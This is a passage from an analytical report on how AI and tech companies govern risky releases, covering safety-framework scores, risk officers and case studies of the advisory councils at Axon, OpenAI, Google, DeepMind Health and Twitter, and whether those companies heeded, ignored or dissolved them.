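| Meta | 21% | 15% | Mention of a specific leadership team |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | Heavy use of discretionary wording |
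| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Named senior executives own the risks |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Vague rules on whether to go ahead |

The December 2025 version found a board-level risk committee at three of the twelve companies. Risk committees made up of managers were rarer, and only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, described one in detail. Its members were the company's top lawyer and three executives responsible for AI or technology risk. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

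Ten of the twelve developers did reasonably well on having a clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed, but most had nobody whose job was to challenge that decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Even at Anthropic, which scored best, Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or checks other people's. An officer who does both has to check their own decisions.

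These scores rate documents and may be a poor guide to what companies do. A company with an impressive framework would score well even if it ignored it, and careful procedures that a company kept private would not make up for a thin framework. xAI had promised to share its test results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. A draft of its framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those limits.

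The ranking also depends on what the graders count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also looked at the companies' research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The researchers graded whether companies described a process, not whether the process was any good. In their example, a company earns credit for hiring outside auditors who lack independence or skill. A company could earn the same credit for a board committee of the chief executive's friends as for one of sceptical experts.

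The grades are also out of date. A revised version of the evaluation notes that Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, but it still grades the May 2025 version. OpenAI has also added to its rules since then.

### Who signs off elsewhere, and who could stop them

At Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, employees appear to approve releases. Meta's framework refers to a leadership team, and Microsoft's gives authority over risk to designated senior executives. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the job. Google DeepMind has the staff council described earlier. Under xAI's framework, the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves its managers to decide what those words mean and whether to act on them.

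Their boards could presumably intervene, as any company's board can. But their directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing or other large businesses, and may hear about a model only if managers think it worth mentioning. Because so little is on record about what these boards are told, it is even harder to connect changes in their membership to a release than it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

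Less is known about China's leading developers. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI made the promise in Seoul but had not published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their evaluation. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. These companies may have internal reviews, but no published framework names who conducts them. Chinese rules from 2023 give an outsider, the national internet regulator, a say. Companies must register many public chatbots with it and pass a security assessment before launch. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content, so it may not catch a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

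Outside testers have little formal power at any of the twelve companies. No company promised in its framework to let testers write and publish their findings without interference, and no framework scored above 25% for giving outsiders a role in designing the tests. A company that dislikes a tester's conclusion can therefore launch anyway and may be able to keep the conclusion private.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a breach. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a commitment that a company "may consider" something is hard to breach.

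The US government has had a more visible effect. 杨 reports in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, a Chinese news article on Bernanke's appointment, that in June 2026 Anthropic temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models offline after a dispute with the Trump administration over their cybersecurity. A powerful outsider can evidently help get a model withdrawn without a board seat. But officials can act only on dangers they know about, and they usually learn about a new model later than the company's own directors could.

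## External advisory councils that were heeded, ignored or dissolved

An advisory council has no power over the company it advises, unlike the US government, which can press a company to withdraw a model. Managers can decline the council's advice, stop asking for it or close the council. If the council's makeup changes decisions, it does so because its members argue well, managers respect them, or other people pay attention to their public objections.

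Councils at five technology companies left enough of a record to compare. Each company chose the first members of its own council.

| Council | Members | Main advice | What the company did | What happened to the council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | 12 or 13 experts in AI, law, policing and civil liberties | No face recognition on body cameras (2019); no trial of Taser drones (2022) | Agreed in 2019; announced a larger drone plan in 2022, then paused it | Nine members resigned |
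| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, from 2025 | Eight researchers and clinicians | No erotic mode for ChatGPT | Planned to go ahead, then postponed it indefinitely | Still listed in June 2026, with six members |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019 | Eight academics, executives and public figures | None, because it never met | | Google closed it after nine days |
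| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016–2018 | Unpaid doctors, technologists and public figures | More openness about patient data and the business model | Accepted some of the criticism | Ended when Google took over the product |
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, 2016–2022 | About 100 outside groups by 2022 | Ways to limit abuse and protect children | Largely stopped consulting it under a new owner | The company closed it by email |

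### Face recognition on police cameras

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, and says more than 95% of American state and local police forces use its technology. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) lists the fields its ethics board covered as AI, computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy. Barry Friedman, a law professor who founded the Policing Project at New York University, chaired the board.

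In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras because it thought the technology was too unreliable, and less reliable for some races and for women. It said Axon should at least wait until the software was much more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras for the time being, but said it would keep researching it.

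Axon's decision to hold off on selling face recognition to police is the clearest public case of an AI company following its council's advice on a product, but the board wasn't the only pressure on it. San Francisco had banned its own police from using face recognition a month earlier. According to an Associated Press article in the Daily Herald, a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and larger technology companies to pause sales to police. Axon wasn't yet selling face recognition, so it gave up only possible future income.

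It is hard to say whether a different board would have given other advice. The evidence of racial bias was public, and a board of only engineers might have objected on the basis of the error rates alone, while a board of mostly police chiefs might have accepted some errors in exchange for more arrests.

Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media, promote laws to control licence plate readers, and set up a separate panel of community representatives. The social media tool probably attracted much less public attention than face recognition did, which makes the board's advice a likelier reason for the withdrawal. The resigning members had some interest in showing that their years on the board were worthwhile, but Axon's own announcements had already confirmed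 the most important example.

### Taser drones for schools

Axon first told the board about an armed drone more than a year before the crisis of 2022. The company proposed selling the drone to police for use where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members worried that police would misuse it, use force more often, and harm Black and other heavily policed communities most. In spring 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a small trial. Because Axon could run the trial anyway, they also drew up the controls it would need and began a public report.

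On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would help trigger them. The plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected, and the board had never considered it.

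Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. Fortune (2022) reports that he said the only workable response to a mass shooter at present was another person with a gun, and that "we need better solutions". In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman says he "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step the board's operating principles required.

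Nine members resigned on 6 June. There were 13 members in all according to the Policing Project's press release, but 12 according to Fortune and The Markup. The 8–4 vote included 12 people, so a thirteenth member may have been absent or abstained.

Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had supported it or not voted. That person's objection can't have been simply that Axon wanted to arm a drone. In their statement, the resigning members complained about the surveillance, Axon's decision to bypass them, and what many of them saw as exploitation of the shootings.

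The board's makeup changed somewhat between 2019 and 2022, but Friedman chaired it throughout and it kept a similar mix of expertise. It seems to have been about as willing to object in both years, so its makeup poorly explains why Axon followed its advice in 2019 but bypassed it in 2022. The chief executive's attachment to the product explains this better. Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, imagines a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. There is no sign that he was as committed to face recognition.

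For the trial to win a majority, three of the eight opponents would have had to change sides. Even then, the board would have approved only a small police trial, and Smith announced the school plan without asking for any approval. A board more favorable to the trial probably would not have prevented the announcement either.

The resignations of nine members of Axon's ethics board may have affected the company's plans for a Taser drone. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith said the same day that Axon was pausing the project to consult more widely. He said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation" and that the response had helped the company better appreciate the issues. He also regretted that some members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

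Eight members had already told Axon in private that they opposed a much smaller plan, but that hadn't stopped Smith. Four days after his announcement, the same people objected in public, and he paused the plan. Many others had criticised the drones by then, so Axon might have paused without the resignations. But losing nine of its own chosen experts at once must have made the plan harder to defend to police forces, schools and investors. Members who depended on Axon for work, or who liked the idea of armed drones, would have been less likely to leave.

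### What Axon did next

The pause didn't end the project. In January 2023 the former members published a report recommending safety and accuracy thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any drone used force. That April Axon said it still saw a future for robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons, though the idea was at an early stage. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. The company also said it had not shipped any Taser drones.

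Axon defended the idea to its shareholders after a charitable foundation asked them to vote to end it. The company estimated that police could have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, and that drones and better handheld Tasers together might avert up to 72%. Axon didn't share the analysis behind these figures when The Markup asked about it. If the figures are roughly right, the board's caution could lead to avoidable deaths, which is a reason to take seriously the four members who voted for the trial.

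In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. An Axon executive vice president leads the new council, which reviews a limited number of products a year. As of September 2023 its website carried no public reports from the council. Axon changed both who led the body and what it could do, so if the new council objects less often, outsiders can't easily tell which change was responsible.

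Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras that could detect the faces of about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Axon supplied the cameras and Corsight AI the matching software. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks of testing.

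Smith called the trial early field research rather than a product launch. Edmonton Police Service said its oversight commission and a committee of senior officers would review the results before deciding on further tests in 2026. It also said it had submitted a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner. Friedman, who, according to UNB, helped block the technology in 2019, told the Associated Press he feared Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate and expert review.

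The trial may be consistent with the 2019 advice, which allowed for using face recognition once it became accurate and fair enough. Software has improved a great deal since then, but someone has to judge whether it has improved enough, and the board that set those conditions no longer exists. Advice to delay a product can lapse without anyone openly rejecting it.

### OpenAI's well-being council

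OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI after parents claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to their children's deaths. In one case, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

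OpenAI introduced the eight members on 14 October 2025. Most of them studied how technology affects mental health or child development. They included a psychiatrist, a former paediatrician who had led a large health foundation, and a computer scientist who studies online technology and mental health. None was primarily a specialist in suicide prevention, which was surprising given the lawsuits. OpenAI did have a separate network of more than 250 physicians, and its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that some of them specialised in crisis intervention.

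Hours after the council's launch, Sam Altman announced, without warning his staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults. OpenAI's stated principle was to "treat adult users like adults", and Altman added that the company was not the world's "elected moral police". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, he also suggested the feature would help growth and revenue.

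The council discussed the plan with OpenAI in January 2026 and unanimously opposed it. Members argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The council raised this danger even though it had no suicide-prevention specialist. A specialist might have specified which users were most at risk or what the chatbot should do when a sexual conversation turned to self-harm.

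OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Five of the eight members would have had to change their minds to produce a majority for the plan, and even that probably wouldn't have made a difference in January, since the company wasn't waiting for their approval.

Members had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given 12 million of them access to adult mode. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system was foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI planned to allow only erotic text at first, not images, audio or video.

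### Why OpenAI postponed the erotic mode

OpenAI planned to launch the erotic mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. A spokesperson said the company had more urgent work, including making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

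Later that month the company gave a different reason. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely and wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. The Journal reported the council's vote between the two announcements, so its report could have influenced only the second.

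Emotional attachment was one of the council's main concerns in January, so the new reason is some evidence that its advice had an effect. But OpenAI's own employees had raised similar concerns, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures:

- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.
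- Some investors saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation.
- At least eight lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.
- Some staff doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission.

The Next Web suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, because OpenAI was also closing its video app Sora that week and cutting other side projects. The council's approval of the erotic mode wouldn't have fixed the age checks or the filters, or persuaded investors that the feature was worth the trouble. OpenAI would probably have delayed the feature under most plausible councils, though different advisers might have given less support to staff who opposed it.

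Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the erotic mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained. OpenAI hasn't said it has abandoned the idea. If it tries again, the council that reviews the plan will have a different makeup. By June 2026 the company's page listed only six members and no longer included the psychiatrist Sara Johansen or the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski. The page gives no reason, and no public evidence connects their departure to the erotic mode.

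OpenAI seems to have heeded the council more readily on features it already wanted to build. Before formally launching the council, the company consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the messages to parents. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it had worked with the council and its physicians on a feature that lets an adult user name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support.

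Here the members' expertise may well have mattered. A psychologist who works with teenagers can probably foresee better than a security expert how a badly worded alert would affect a family. But these examples come from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing to listen, and improving the wording is a much smaller concession than giving up a product.

### Google's council of nine days

Google's council is the one whose fate depended most clearly on its makeup. In March 2019 the company named eight outside members to discuss difficult questions about its use of AI, such as face recognition and fairness. They included several AI researchers, a philosopher and a former American diplomat.

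Two other appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and many Google employees had recently protested against Google's work on military drones. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, decided not to serve.

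Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment". The company said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

With a less controversial member in James's seat, the council would probably have held its first meeting, so its makeup very likely decided whether it survived. But Google might still have found the council easy to ignore when deciding what to release, because it would have met only a few times a year and had no power.

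There was also a serious argument for the appointment. AI affects people of all political views, and a council of people who agree with Google's employees may miss objections that much of the public would raise. Researchers who study diverse groups find that real disagreement can improve discussion. But participants in those experiments can't choose whom they work with, while Google's employees could refuse to accept the council. Schuett and his co-authors' warning about controversial appointments applies here, although a company that always followed it might create a council that nobody outside its own circle trusted.

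Google could perhaps have kept a wide range of views on the council by involving employees before it announced the members, or by asking an outside organisation to choose them. Either change might have made James's appointment less likely, or easier for her opponents to accept. By letting the council collapse over one or two seats, Google also lost the advice of members hardly anyone had objected to.

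### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company Google bought in 2014, created its panel of independent reviewers in 2016. Its health division had built Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. The app used conventional rules rather than AI, but the division also hoped to develop AI for hospitals. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test the app, and many people objected when they found out.

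DeepMind chose the reviewers, who were unpaid and included doctors, technology specialists and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. Unlike most company councils, they could commission their own investigations and publish their conclusions every year.

The reviewers' first report, in July 2017, criticised the original agreement on patient data as unclear and said DeepMind should have involved patients and the public earlier. The reviewers also hired security testers, who found mostly minor weaknesses. In the same week, Britain's data regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, and DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and its rules on patient data were.

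In their second report, in 2018, the reviewers asked DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google. They feared that hospitals could become dependent on one company. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google itself, and the panel ended. DeepMind said it had designed the panel to oversee a British organisation, so the structure was unlikely to suit a global one.

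There is no public evidence that the company ended the panel as punishment for its criticism. A friendlier group of reviewers would probably have lost its role in the same reorganisation. The timing was still unfortunate, because Google absorbed the team only months after the reviewers had asked how separate DeepMind would remain. The reviewers had the expertise to ask the right question and the freedom to publish it, but no power to decide how separate DeepMind would be.

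DeepMind's record also suggests that a council's lifespan is a poor measure of how much it does. The panel published two critical reports in about two years, while a council that lasts a decade because it avoids conflict may do much less.

### A new owner at Twitter

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council advised on subjects such as harassment, child sexual exploitation and suicide prevention, but had no vote on the company's decisions. It began in 2016 with about 40 organisations and later grew to around 100. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff. Three council members resigned on 8 December, saying that users' safety was declining. Four days later, less than an hour before the remaining members were due to meet company representatives, Twitter emailed them to say it was closing the council.

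In the email, Twitter said it was reconsidering how to get outside advice and had decided that the council wasn't the best way to do so. Adding different experts would hardly have saved the council, since the new owner had his own ideas about moderation and the council had no legal right to exist. The contrast with Axon also shows that resigning achieves little when the person in charge doesn't mind losing the members.

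### When resigning is worth it

Resignation is the strongest measure most council members can take, but they can use it only once. When the Axon members resigned, they gave up what they described as "an unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning, and the chance to influence later products.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council will advise on 20 more products and that a member who stays would change the company's decision on 5% of them, or one product on average. If resigning has a 60% chance of stopping the product now in dispute, that is an average of 0.6 products. Resigning is then the better choice only if stopping this product matters at least about 1.7 times as much as changing an ordinary decision. Many members would say that stopping a weapon in schools matters that much, but stopping a badly worded message to parents plainly doesn't.

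Nine people leaving together probably have a much better chance of changing a company's decision than one, because more newspapers will report it and the company can't easily dismiss the complaint as a personal quarrel. Group resignations can still fail, as when three of eleven members resigned from the FDA panel on aducanumab and the approval stood. What a company stands to lose also matters, and Axon sells to public bodies that answer to voters.

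The makeup of a council affects whether its members can threaten to resign and explain why. A tenured professor or a lawyer with other clients can leave an unpaid or part-time role without much hardship. A consultant who hopes for work from the company would find this harder, and a member whose reputation depends on influence with the company may also hesitate. Social independence therefore matters for a different reason on an advisory council than on a board of directors, because resigning in this way is the council members' main power.

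Public resignations also carry a risk, because a company that has seen nine advisers resign may choose the next ones for their loyalty or tell them less. A company executive led Axon's successor council, which published no reports on its website. That is consistent with Axon trying to avoid another public break, although the company might also have wanted a council closer to its product teams.

### Advice that outsiders never hear about

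The cases above are a biased sample, because councils attract attention mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose a company quietly follows 12 of a council's 20 recommendations, rejects seven without complaint from the members, and rejects one, prompting resignations. Newspapers will report only that last rejection, even though the company followed 60% of the council's advice.

Axon may also have dropped some products between 2019 and 2022 because it expected Friedman's board to object. Even the board's members might not have known about any such successes.

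Companies can appear more receptive to advice than they are by announcing what they accepted and not mentioning the rest. OpenAI has described how its council improved the tone of parental notifications, but the public learned of the council's unanimous vote against the erotic mode from a newspaper. Neither company announcements nor press reports of rejected advice are a sound basis for estimating how often OpenAI follows its advisers.

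A regular public list of a council's advice and the company's responses would give a much fairer picture of the council's influence, provided it left out details that could help criminals or competitors. DeepMind's reviewers came closest to this with their annual reports. Axon's board also published reports and recommendations, but The Markup found by September 2023 that they seemed to have disappeared from the company's website, and that the board's old web address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drones.
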